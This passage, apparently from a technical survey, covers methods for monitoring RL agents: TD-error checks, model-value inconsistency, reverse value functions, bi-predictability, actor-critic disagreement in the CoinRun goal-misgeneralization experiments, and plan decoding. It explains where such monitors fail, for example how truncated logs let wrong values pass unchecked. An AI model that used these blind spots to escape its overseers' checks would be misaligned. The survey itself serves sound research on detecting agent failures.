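Every value is now wrong even though every TD error is still zero. Suppose the robot's log stops just after the collection. With c equal to 9, the starting state's value rises from 11 to 20, and the next state's value rises from 10 to 20. The TD error is 2 + 0.9 × 20 − 20, which is still zero. The starting state's value is now nearly twice the return the robot will get, but only the missing delivery step would show a nonzero error, of 10 − 20 = −10.

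This trick fails if the agent visits the same state twice, because that state would need two different values. The added amount also grows with every step, so a wrong value at the end of a long log allows only a small error at the beginning. TD errors therefore leave only the values near the end of a truncated log unchecked. With γ at 0.99, an error of 100 in the last state's value allows an error of about 37 in the value 100 steps earlier, but only 0.004 in the value 1,000 steps earlier.

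### Why small errors don't guarantee accurate values

Real agents rarely have TD errors of exactly zero, so a monitor has to interpret small ones. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied how well these errors indicate the accuracy of an agent's values. They distinguish the Bellman error, which is the TD error averaged over chance, from the value error, which is the gap between an estimated value and the true one. (They define the TD error with the opposite sign, which doesn't affect its size.)

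They prove that an agent's values can be arbitrarily wrong and still have zero Bellman error on a log whenever the log lacks a state that the policy would go on to visit. Their smallest example is a one-step version of the truncated log. It has two states and no rewards, and the log contains only the step from the first state to the second. Both true values are zero, but if the agent assigns C to the first state and C/γ to the second, the error on the logged step is zero for any C.

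Even a complete log doesn't solve the problem, because errors that neighbouring states share largely cancel in the TD error. If every value is 1 too high and γ is 0.99, every TD error has a size of only 0.01. If each value is 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the average size is about 1, a hundred times larger, even though the values are equally inaccurate. At this discount factor, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

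Fujimoto and colleagues then tested whether this happens in practice. They took expert controllers for five simulated robots and trained neural networks to predict the controllers' returns, using three methods:

- Bellman residual minimization (BRM) adjusts the values to make the squared TD errors as small as possible.
- Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) moves each value towards the reward plus the discounted next value, and holds the next value fixed while it does so.
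- Monte Carlo estimation fits the values directly to the returns that the controller earned.

When trained on a million steps of the controller's own behaviour, BRM had the lowest Bellman error and Monte Carlo the highest, but BRM typically had the highest value error. The gap widened when the data came from noisier versions of the controller. The results for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, show how far the two measures can diverge. Value error is given as a fraction of the average true value.

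| Method | Source of the data | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRM | The controller itself | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| FQE | The controller itself | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| BRM | The noisiest version | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| FQE | The noisiest version | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisiest data, BRM's squared Bellman error was about 7,000 times smaller than FQE's, but its values were about six times less accurate. These data lack many of the states and actions that the expert controller would go on to reach, so BRM can set their values to whatever makes the errors on the logged steps disappear. Randomness can't explain the result, because the simulators and the controllers being evaluated are deterministic.

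These findings are a reason not to rank different agents by the size of their TD errors, as the Frogger results also suggest. Tracking one agent's errors over time is easier to justify. When Fujimoto and colleagues compared only value functions trained by the same method, using data from the controller itself, Bellman error and value error were strongly correlated. This supports tracking only indirectly, because they compared networks during training and didn't monitor a deployed agent. But looking for a rise above an agent's own baseline at least doesn't require treating the absolute size of its errors as a measure of accuracy.

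Keeping the signs of the errors also helps. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the value error of a state equals the average signed Bellman error over the states that follow, weighted by how soon and how often the policy visits them, and divided by 1 − γ. This is the sum derived above, in expectation. A monitor can therefore check the agent's initial prediction exactly if it records whole episodes, but not if it stores only the average size of the errors.

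### Checking values without a reward

TD checks need a reward at every step to compute the TD error. A simulator or a game supplies one automatically, but a delivery robot at work may receive no reward, or may receive it only days later, once the customer's satisfaction is known.

A simple substitute is to watch only the values. Goal conduciveness, another measure in the IxDRL toolkit, is the rate at which V rises or falls over the last few steps, scaled between −1 and 1. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that large changes may reveal unexpected external events. This measure would reveal the damaged parcel, because V drops from 11 to 5 instead of to 10, but not the customer's smaller payment, because the episode ends before any value can reflect it.

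An agent that has learned a model of its environment offers another possibility. Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compare the agent's value function with the values that its model implies. The model predicts the next state and reward for each action, so the agent can estimate the value of its current state in several ways:

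1. Take V of the current state directly.
2. Imagine one step with the model, then add the predicted reward to the discounted V of the imagined state.
3. Imagine two steps, add both predicted rewards with their discounts, and finish with the discounted V of the second imagined state.
4. Continue in the same way for longer imagined sequences.

If the model and the value function are both accurate, all the estimates agree. Model-value inconsistency is the spread of these estimates, which Filos and colleagues usually measure as a standard deviation.

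In the robot's usual building, all three estimates are 11. In an unfamiliar building, its value function still gives 11, and its model still predicts 2 points for the collection. But the value function gives the imagined state after the collection only 6, and the model predicts only 3 points for the delivery. The three estimates are now 11, 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4, and 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. Their standard deviation is about 2.6, and the robot can compute it before taking a step.

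Filos and colleagues first tried this on a grid of 25 squares, with training data that didn't include the top-left square. The estimates differed more for that square than for the squares in the data. The researchers then trained agents on five games from Procgen, a suite that can generate new levels on demand, and varied the number of training levels. Inconsistency was always low on training levels and higher on new ones. Training on more levels reduced inconsistency and improved scores on new levels. The Procgen results come from three training runs per setting.

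The signal also helped agents choose actions. When Filos and colleagues made the grid's moves more random after training, an agent that avoided squares with high inconsistency coped better with the change. They also tested a simulated walker that received no reward unless it did fairly well. Dreamer, an existing model-based agent, scored 80 out of 1,000 on the hardest version. Planning with the average of the estimates raised the score to 210, and seeking out states with high inconsistency raised it to 330. These gains are evidence that the spread reflects what an agent has yet to learn. Filos and colleagues don't claim that the signal works better than comparing several separately trained value functions, which needs more parameters.

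This check measures unfamiliarity, so it can miss changes in a familiar setting. If the customer starts paying 6 instead of 10, the robot's model and value function will both still predict 10, so their inconsistency is zero even though the TD error is −4. Conversely, in the unfamiliar building, the estimates may disagree widely even if V happens to be right and the TD errors are zero.

The model and value function can also be wrong in the same way. Filos and colleagues mention "degenerate but self-consistent solutions" as a danger of training the two to agree, and argue that training both on real data avoids it. Dreamer's value function, however, learns only from sequences the model generates, and this training pushes it towards agreement with the model. Low inconsistency is therefore weaker evidence that such an agent's values are right, because training can produce agreement even where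 the model is wrong.

### Predicting the past

Value functions normally predict what will happen next. In *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson (2020) instead estimate what must have happened for the agent to reach its current state. An operator can compare that estimate with a running total that the agent keeps.

In one example, a small drone moves between four locations in a ring, L1 to L4, with a charger at L4. Each clockwise move uses 2% of the battery, and each counterclockwise move uses 1%. The owner returns after several weeks, finds the drone at L1, and wants to know whether its battery level is normal. An ordinary value function can't answer this, because it predicts how much energy the drone will use before its next charge, not how much it should have used since its last one.

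A reverse value function can. The drone keeps a total of the energy used since it last left the charger, adding the cost of each move. Zhang and colleagues write this total as

Ḡₜ = Rₜ + γ(Sₜ₋₁)·Ḡₜ₋₁

where Rₜ is the energy used by the latest move. The discount depends on the previous location. It is 0 at the charger, which resets the total, and 1 everywhere else. The reverse value of a location is the average total for a drone found there after a long time. Learning it works like ordinary TD learning, except that each estimate is corrected towards the estimate for the previous location plus the cost of the latest move. The drone stores only the current total, so it needs no log of its journey.

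The experiment used a drone that should move counterclockwise 90% of the time. After a malfunction, it moved clockwise 90% of the time instead. If we ignore failed moves and changes of direction, we can work out the energy used on the way from the charger to each location:

| Location | Normal route | Route after the malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| L3 | 1% | 6% |
| L2 | 2% | 4% |
| L1 | 3% | 2% |

A drone at L3 is easy to diagnose, but a single reading at L1 gives much weaker evidence because the two routes differ there by only one percentage point.

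Averages alone don't show whether a difference is large enough to matter, so Zhang and colleagues learned a distribution of totals for each location. They represented it with 20 quantiles and smoothed each one with a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. Their anomaly score is 1 minus the predicted probability of a total within 1 point of the observed one. They trained on data from a drone that moved in each direction half the time, then let the drone follow its intended policy for 10,000 normal steps and 10,000 faulty ones. Averaged over 30 runs, the score rose after the fault began, both for the reversed direction and for an engine that used an extra 2% of battery on half its steps.

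A raised score doesn't distinguish between these causes, because a fault in the policy and a fault in the engine both change how much energy the drone uses. But the check is more practical than the TD error after deployment, because the drone can measure its own battery even if it receives no rewards.

The score doesn't behave like a probability of anomaly, although Zhang and colleagues call it one. Even if the learned totals were identical, the smoothing would put 32% of the probability more than 1 point from their shared value, so the score can never fall below 0.32. The score also rises when totals vary widely in normal operation. If they follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, only 16% lie within 1 point of the average, so even a reading equal to the average scores 0.84.

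This probably explains the results of their second test, which used a simulated robot arm called Reacher. The score again rose after the faults began, but Zhang and colleagues report scores above 0.8. They attribute these mainly to the higher variance of the rewards and warn of more false alarms. They also say simple heuristics outperformed their method in both tests. The experiments support reverse value functions as a lightweight option for devices with little memory, but don't settle how to choose an alarm threshold.

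### Comparing predicted and actual observations

All the checks so far depend on rewards or some other running quantity, such as battery use. They can miss a change, such as the robot's wheels starting to slip, if it doesn't affect the predictions of those quantities. Comparing predicted observations with actual ones can reveal such a change directly.

In a small environment, a table counting the outcomes of each action in each state is enough for this check. If moving down from one square has led to the square below in all of 500 attempts, any other outcome is worth investigating, but if it has done so in only 250, another failure is unsurprising. The Frogger study used frequencies like these to count hard-to-predict outcomes, and showed that such an outcome can mean the agent's sensors are too limited, even if the environment itself follows fixed rules.

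Robots with continuous sensor readings rarely encounter exactly the same situation twice, so they need a learned model instead of a table. One way to raise an alarm is to wait for the next observation and measure how far it is from the model's prediction. Another is to train several models on different samples of the data and measure how much their predictions disagree, which can be done before the agent acts.

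Sequeira and Gervasio use disagreement between models to measure what they call familiarity. Each model predicts the next state, and the toolkit computes the average distance between the predictions. Familiarity is highest when the models agree. Only one of their three agents, Hopper, had the necessary models. Its average familiarity was close to the maximum, as one would expect from a well-trained robot in its usual environment. They didn't change the environment to see whether familiarity would fall.

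A drawback of comparing whole observations is that many details are irrelevant to the task. If someone repaints a warehouse, several models may predict different colours for the next wall while the robot still delivers parcels correctly. Filos and colleagues give this as a reason to compare values, which depend only on the rewards the agent expects.

Randomness causes false alarms here, as it does with the TD error, so the IxDRL toolkit measures it separately, as stochasticity. For Breakout, the toolkit based this measure on the spread of the agent's predicted returns. When Sequeira and Gervasio sorted the Breakout runs into groups, the group with the highest stochasticity also had the highest average score, at 359. In these runs the agent sent the ball above the bricks, where it bounced around and destroyed them from behind. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that the agent received different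 rewards in what looked like the same situation, since its moves had no effect while the ball was there. An operator who stopped the agent when it became unpredictable would have interrupted its most successful strategy.

### Bi-predictability

A more recent proposal drops the model as well, and measures how strongly observations and actions are related over a stretch of time. Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, call the measure bi-predictability, or P:

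P = MI(S,A; S′) / [ H(S) + H(A) + H(S′) ]

S is the current observation, A the action and S′ the next observation. H is entropy, which measures in bits how much a quantity varies. MI is mutual information, the number of bits of information that S and A together provide about S′. P is 0 if they provide none, and it can't exceed 0.5.

For example, an agent might control a lamp with a push switch. At each step it observes whether the lamp is on and tosses a coin to decide whether to press the switch. The lamp's current state, the press and the lamp's next state each vary by one bit, which adds up to three bits.

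| Behaviour of the lamp | Shared information | P |
|---|---|---|
| Each press switches it on or off | 1 bit | 0.33 |
| It turns on or off at random | 0 bits | 0 |
| It alternates between on and off, whatever the agent does | 1 bit | 0.33 |

P distinguishes the working lamp from the random one, but not from the alternating one, where the switch has stopped working. The next state is fully predictable for both the working and alternating lamps, and P doesn't measure whether the prediction comes from the action or from the previous observation.

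Hafez and colleagues add three signals. Forward uncertainty is what remains unknown about the next observation once we know the current observation and action. Backward uncertainty is what remains unknown about the current observation and action once we know the next observation. The third signal is the difference between the two. None of them distinguishes the two lamp cases, since forward uncertainty is 0 bits and backward uncertainty is 1 bit in both. The lamp is an artificial example, but it shows that an agent can lose all control over its environment without any of the four signals changing.

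Hafez and colleagues tested the signals on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. They used 21 trained agents, 11 from one training algorithm and 10 from another, and froze their policies. Each agent ran for 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. The first 14 episodes were normal and provided a baseline, and a disturbance began in episode 15. There were eight disturbances:

- random noise of 1%, 3% or 4% in the robot's actions
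- random noise of 1% or 3% in its observations
- a force of 5 or 10 newtons on its torso
- a 10% increase in gravity

Each step involves 40 continuous numbers, too many to estimate mutual information directly. Hafez and colleagues sorted each number into one of three bins, grouped the results by body part, and computed the signals over windows of 300 steps, with a new window starting every 50 steps. They chose three bins by trial, because four gave unreliable estimates. The value of P, which was about 0.33 in normal running, partly depends on this choice.

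A signal raised an alarm when it moved more than three standard deviations from its baseline average. For 89.3% of the disturbances, at least one of the four signals raised an alarm. The same rule applied to the reward detected 44.0%. The median delay was 42 windows for the four signals together and 184 for the reward. A new window starts every 50 steps, so these delays are about 2,100 and 9,200 steps, or roughly two and nine episodes. Even the shorter delay contradicts Hafez and colleagues' description of the disruption as immediately detectable.

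Some of the advantage comes from having four chances to raise an alarm instead of one. But even on their own, the signals had median delays of 67 to 75 windows, less than half the delay for the reward.

The detection rate is harder to interpret, because Hafez and colleagues don't report how often the alarms would have gone off without a disturbance. The 36 episodes from the onset to the end contain 120 non-overlapping windows. If nothing had changed and a signal followed a normal distribution, it would cross the threshold at least once in those windows about 28% of the time. With four independent signals, the chance that at least one would cross rises to about 73%. The real signals are correlated, which lowers the second figure, and the real windows overlap, which raises both. These rough estimates suggest that false alarms could account for a substantial part of the 89.3% detection rate.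 Running the same agents for 50 undisturbed episodes would show how often false alarms occur.

The number of agents in the detection analysis is also unclear. Hafez and colleagues say they excluded five of the 21 because those agents' rewards were too unstable before the disturbance to set a threshold. But they report 168 trials (21 agents times eight disturbances) rather than the 128 that 16 agents would give, and their statistical test also uses 21 agents. If the unstable agents were included, the comparison may include thresholds that Hafez and colleagues considered unreliable.

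The alarms also don't show that the disturbances did any harm. When only their signals detected a disturbance, Hafez and colleagues interpret this as silent degradation. But a 1% change in the robot's movements might be an early sign of wear, or it might never matter. The signals can't distinguish the two because they contain no information about reward.

Five of the eight disturbances affected the robot's sensors or motors, and Hafez and colleagues classify these as degradation of the agent. The other three affected the robot's surroundings. The policy was the same before and after every disturbance, so the experiment doesn't test whether bi-predictability can detect an agent that has learned the wrong behaviour.

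## Do the agent's actions follow from its own values and plans?

An agent that keeps choosing the worse of two actions can pass the prediction checks, as long as its critic accurately predicts the resulting returns. Comparing its actions with its values would expose the problem.

### Why an actor and its critic can come apart

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common actor-critic algorithm, trains the actor and the critic on different objectives, which Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) set out in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. The critic minimises the squared difference between its value estimate V(s) and a target computed from recent runs. The actor uses the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. It makes an action more likely if the advantage is positive and less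 likely if it is negative. The actor also gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied.

Neither the actor's nor the critic's objective penalizes disagreement between the two. The critic affects the actor only through the advantages used in training. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic, so nothing corrects a mismatch that appears in a new situation.

The actor and critic often share some parameters. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this standard practice for agents that learn from images. When Garcin and colleagues gave a PPO agent separate networks instead, the two networks learned different information. Compared with a shared network, the critic's network held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's held 20% less. The actor's network held 23% more information about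 which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's held 48% less.

Garcin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It can choose the right action based only on whether the current part is defective. But its return also depends on how many parts are left, so the critic needs information that the actor doesn't need.

### The CoinRun experiments

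In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives the only reward, which is 10, and ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dealt with obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

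The reward was correct throughout. This is goal misgeneralization, which Langosco and colleagues also define formally. It arose because reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same thing in training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Agents trained without those levels still missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they didn't ignore it entirely.

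To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its average values across 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, and a visible coin made no discernible difference at any stage. High values near the wall were accurate in training, because the coin was always there, but the critic wrongly kept predicting a reward there when the coin was somewhere else.

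At this point, the actor runs to the wall, where the critic's values are highest, so the two seem to agree. Langosco and colleagues tested whether the actor was following those values by making the end wall permeable. An actor that followed them would stop at the wall, or come back after passing through it. The actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. In the run they present as typical, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just left of the wall.

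The critic had therefore learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Neither had learned to get the coin. Their goals differed even though they shared most of their image-processing layers.

We can't tell from the disagreement between the actor and the critic which goal the designers intended. Given the same records, the actor would be right and the critic wrong if the designers had wanted the agent to run as far right as possible, and the reverse would be true if they had wanted it to stop at the wall. We also can't learn from the comparison that the coin matters, which people know only because they know what the game is for.

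The comparison also depended on an unusual environment. In the ordinary test levels, with a solid wall, running right generally leads to higher values, so the actor's choices match the critic's values even when the agent skips the coin. The TD error would barely reveal the problem either. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so an agent that stands at the wall with a constant value v and receives no reward has a TD error of only 0.999v − v, or −0.001v, at each step.

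### How to score the disagreement

A simple score is the value that the chosen action gives up compared with the best one:

value lost = highest Q(s,a′) over all actions a′ − Q(s,a)

In the middle square of the three-square maze, moving down is worth 0.9 and moving up is worth about 0.73, so an actor that moves up loses 0.17. If it moves up 80% of the time, it loses 0.14 on average.

If the Q-values are correct for the best possible policy, the discounted sum of these losses over a run equals, on average, the return that the agent gives up. For example, an agent that moves up once from the middle square and then goes straight to the exit earns 0.73 instead of 0.9, so it gives up 0.17. If the critic is wrong, as in CoinRun, the score still measures disagreement between the agent's actions and its critic, but it no longer measures lost return.

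Many critics, including those in PPO, estimate only V(s). Computing the score then requires substituting r + γ·V(s′) for Q(s,a) for every available action, but an ordinary log records the reward and next state only for the action the agent took. The rest can come from the rules of a board game, a simulator that can try each action from the same state, or a learned model, though a learned model's errors will affect the score. If outcomes are random, the calculation also has to average over them.

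Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, used this kind of lookahead on AlphaZero, a system that learns board games by playing against itself. Its network gives a probability for each move and a single value for the position, and a search through possible continuations refines the choice of move. Grupen and colleagues looked up the value of the position after each legal move and converted these values into probabilities with a softmax. They then measured how far AlphaZero's policy was from this value-based policy, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

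misalignment = Σ π(a) · log[ π(a) / π_v(a) ]

Here π(a) is the probability that AlphaZero's policy gives to move a, and π_v(a) is the probability derived from the values.

AlphaZero quickly learned to play noughts and crosses optimally, but its network sometimes picked a winning move while its value estimate predicted a loss. The value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. Because AlphaZero played well with search, its results alone didn't reveal these contradictions.

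For larger games, Grupen and colleagues made AlphaZero play its lowest-rated moves, which led to unfamiliar positions. They then collected endgames with large value errors. The average misalignment in these positions was 1.41 in four-by-four noughts and crosses and 0.98 in Connect Four. Training AlphaZero to choose some of its moves by value, and adding reflected or rotated positions to its training data, reduced these figures to 0.33 and 0.43. The positions were selected for their errors, so the figures don't apply to ordinary play.

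The KL score also penalises agents whose policy and values are both correct. Suppose a player has five legal moves, one of which wins (value 1) while the others lose (value −1). The policy always picks the winning move, and every value is correct. The softmax of these values still gives the winning move a probability of only 0.65, so the misalignment is 0.43. With two legal moves instead of five, it would be 0.13, although the value lost is zero in both cases.

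This may help explain a puzzling result. When Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero from random starting positions, its values became very accurate, but its misalignment was higher than the standard version's. They conclude that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. That is possible, but a decisive policy would get a high misalignment score even if it always chose the move with the highest value.

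### Exploration and near-ties

An agent may take a low-valued action because it is exploring. Agents that learn by Q-learning often choose a small share of their actions at random, and many actor-critic agents draw each action from the actor's probabilities. PPO's bonus for varied choices keeps some probability on actions that seem worse. A log should record the action probabilities and mark random actions. Scoring the actor's most probable action removes the effect of chance. Comparing that score with the probability-weighted average over all actions shows how much value the agent loses by varying its choices.

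If a robot's critic values two corridors at 10 and 9.9 but is typically off by 0.5, choosing the second corridor is only weak evidence that the robot's actions contradict its values. For stronger evidence, the gap between the two values must be large relative to the error in their estimated difference. Errors that affect both corridors equally cancel out, so the critic's overall error can overstate the uncertainty in that difference.

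Small losses can still matter if they recur. With γ at 0.99, losing 0.1 at every step adds up to a discounted total of about 10 over a very long run. A monitor that checks only for large losses at single steps would miss this, so it should also track the discounted sum of all losses.

### Why values don't reveal the intended outcome

Scoring actions one at a time doesn't show what outcome the agent expects from them. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that in general a standard value function can't supply this information after training.

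The example begins with a choice between two actions, neither of which gives a reward. Each leads to a different state, where one action gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1. Rewards are not discounted, so the starting state and both opening actions have a value of 2. These values don't show which reward of 2 the agent is heading for. The theorem applies to tasks with more than one optimal policy.

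The proof still allows some reconstruction, since someone with the complete Q table and a map of the task could start from either opening action and follow the highest values forward. This would show where the agent will go, which may differ from the outcomes that shaped its estimates. For example, Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience, and it stopped taking cards early because it had learned to expect a bust too often. Simulating its future games would show the cautious play but not the mistaken expectation behind it.

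Their remedy is to record the expected outcomes during training. Alongside each Q(s,a), the agent keeps a belief map H(s,a), which lists how often it expects to visit every state and take every action there, with later visits discounted. Each time Q-learning updates a value, it also updates the map:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α · [ 1(s,a) + γ·H(s′,a*) − H(s,a) ]

The learning rate α controls the size of the update. The term 1(s,a) counts the current visit, and a* is the action with the highest value in the next state. This is the ordinary Q-learning update with a count of visits in place of the reward. Multiplying each expected visit count by its reward and adding the results gives Q(s,a).

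Suppose the agent in the example has learned to expect the first route. Its map for the first opening action contains one visit to that action, which gives a reward of 0, and one visit to the later action that gives 2. These rewards add up to the value of 2, and the map shows that the 2 comes from the later action.

Yau and colleagues prove that the map and the values match throughout training if the agent stores both in tables, starts both at zero, and receives a fixed reward for each action in each state. Two of the three Frogger agents would not have met the second condition, because their values started at 5,000. The proof doesn't cover deep Q-learning, where neural networks start with random parameters, although the maps still gave useful approximations in the experiments.

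Storage is another obstacle. The optimized Frogger agent met 348 situations, each with four possible actions, for a total of 1,392 combinations. A full set of belief maps needs an entry for every pair of these combinations, or about 1.9 million entries. Yau and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits small problems best.

Another consistency check compares an agent's belief map with its actual route, but mismatches need careful interpretation. When an agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, its map was more spread out than the real movement. Yau and colleagues attribute this to the agent's coarse view of the cart and pole, which left it uncertain about a future that was in fact fixed. A belief map also wouldn't show whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing the coin or the wall, because the two always appeared together in training.

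### Predicting actions from plans

Some agents plan explicitly, so there is no need to infer their plans from their values. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) tested how well such plans predict behaviour in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes back, so a wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

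For each of four types of agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate neural network to predict the agent's next five actions. They counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right. They also marked a random empty square and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The baseline predictor received only the current state and action, and another also received the agent's inner state.

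| Agent | How it plans | Inner state given to the predictor | Effect on predicting actions | Effect on predicting the marked square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches possible futures in a learned model | The sequence it explored most often | Accuracy rose from 40% to 87% | Clear improvement |
| Thinker | Learns how to use a learned model | All the sequences it imagined | Similar improvement | Clear improvement |
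| DRC | Has no explicit model, but behaves as if it plans | Activations of its recurrent network | Moderate improvement | No improvement |
| IMPALA | Doesn't plan | Activations of a late network layer | Moderate improvement | No improvement |

The 87% for MuZero comes from a predictor that learned how to interpret its plans, so it isn't the rate at which MuZero carries them out. MuZero also searches again before every move, so it can depart from an earlier plan for good reasons. A check that flagged every departure would often flag an agent that had found a better plan.

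Chung and colleagues also tried simulation for DRC and IMPALA. They trained a model of the game, ran each agent's policy in it for five steps, and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the model was nearly perfect. They then made accurate modelling harder in three ways: shrinking the model, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with no move, and showing the agent's position inaccurately. Predictions of actions generally lost less accuracy with plans than with simulation, but results for the marked square were mixed.

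Plans are therefore useful for predicting actions when a good simulator isn't available, at least in this one game. They can be less useful for predicting side effects. Chung and colleagues suggest that DRC and IMPALA may not represent the marked square at all, since it doesn't affect their rewards.

### Plans inside trained networks

The DRC result did not establish whether the DRC's activations contained a plan or just a convenient description of the puzzle. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found evidence of a plan. For each square of the board, they trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict from the agent's activations whether it would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the agent would next enter the square. Both kinds did far better than probes given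 only the board.

The decoded arrows typically formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent appeared to start with an obvious route, find that it was blocked, and switch to a longer one. Making the agent wait five steps before moving improved the predictions, as expected if it was still working out its plan.

Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plan to test whether its behaviour would change too. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations to favour the long route, which the agent would normally avoid. When they altered the network's last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for changes based on random probes. It pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random probes. Altering the first layer had a weaker effect on box routes, with 56.2% against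 31.5%.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan of a DRC agent without probes. They inspected the 96 channels of its network, each holding a grid of numbers corresponding to the board, and found 59 that represented future movements. Some predicted moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others predicted later ones. Erasing what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 of the movement channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference.

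These methods could help check whether the agent follows its decoded plan. The check is partly circular with probes, because Bush and colleagues trained theirs on the agent's later behaviour. If the agent habitually planned one thing and did another, the probes would have learned to decode what it did as its plan. Their interventions are stronger evidence, because they show that changing the activations changes the behaviour.

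A powerful probe might also work out the plan on its own from information about the puzzle. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by using very small probes and comparing them with probes that saw only the board. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies a language-model agent in a navigation task, instead uses a decoder that predicts the whole sequence of moves at once, so that it can't use its earlier guesses to construct a plausible route.

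## Does the agent answer the same question the same way twice?

A neural network with fixed parameters gives the same output for the same input, so repeating a question exactly reveals nothing new unless the agent's choices are partly random. A more useful test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, or should affect it in a known direction. For example, we can ask a robot for a new plan a moment later, rotate a chessboard, or remove a car from a road, and compare the outputs before and after. These checks don't need a reward, but they need a rule for how the two outputs should relate, which a person usually has to write.

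### Comparing successive plans

Many robot policies output a short sequence of actions at a time. The robot carries out the first few, observes the result, and computes a new sequence. If each sequence has 16 actions and the robot carries out 8 of them, the last 8 actions of one sequence cover the same moments as the first 8 of the next. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use this overlap to detect failures while the robot is working, with a measure called STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency).

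Comparing just two plans would be misleading, because these policies choose their plans partly at random. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side might pick a left-hand route now and a right-hand route a moment later, even if its probabilities haven't changed. STAC therefore samples a batch of plans each time and compares the two distributions. The score for a run is the sum of the distances so far:

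η = Σᵢ D(πᵢ, π′ᵢ₊₁)

Here πᵢ is the distribution of actions that plan i gives for the steps it shares with plan i+1, and π′ᵢ₊₁ is plan i+1's distribution for the same steps. D is a statistical distance, such as the KL divergence or the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two sets of samples directly. An alarm goes off when η exceeds a threshold based on successful runs.

To see why the distances are worth adding up, suppose the only question is whether the robot will pass the obstacle on the left, and D is the change in the probability that it will do so from one plan to the next.

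| Run | Probability of passing on the left, in five successive plans | Distances | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot makes up its mind | 50%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 |
| The robot keeps wavering | 60%, 40%, 60%, 40%, 60% | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 |

Normal runs contain jumps of 0.5, so a threshold for single distances would have to tolerate jumps of that size and would never detect the wavering. The sum of the distances passes 0.5 at the third change of plan and keeps growing. Agia and colleagues use a sum because it can detect both distances that are slightly too large throughout a run and large jumps that occur more often than usual. However, the sum can never fall, so a slow but successful run may also set off the alarm.

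In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box. They succeeded in 91% of runs with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. Across both settings, STAC detected 99% of the failures and wrongly flagged 6% of the successful runs. Three other detectors measured how much the robots' observations differed from those in successful runs. With unfamiliar boxes, all three flagged every run, while STAC flagged only 7% of the successful ones. This is good evidence that inconsistent actions are a better sign of failure than unfamiliar observations, at least in this task. But two detectors based on the policy's own training loss and reconstruction errors were almost as accurate overall, at 94% and 95% compared with STAC's 96%. STAC had a clearer lead in a task where the robot pushes a T-shaped block and can choose between several good routes.

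Agia and colleagues also tested STAC on a real robot that pushed a chair. It detected 8 of 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%.

STAC did much worse when robots failed while acting consistently, for example by stalling or confidently putting an object in the wrong place. In simulated tests dominated by such failures, it detected only 44% of all failures. Adding a vision-language model, which received a video of the run and a description of the task, raised the figure to 93%. The description gives the robot's goal, information that STAC lacks. STAC also detects failures as they occur instead of predicting them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) still lists this as a limitation.

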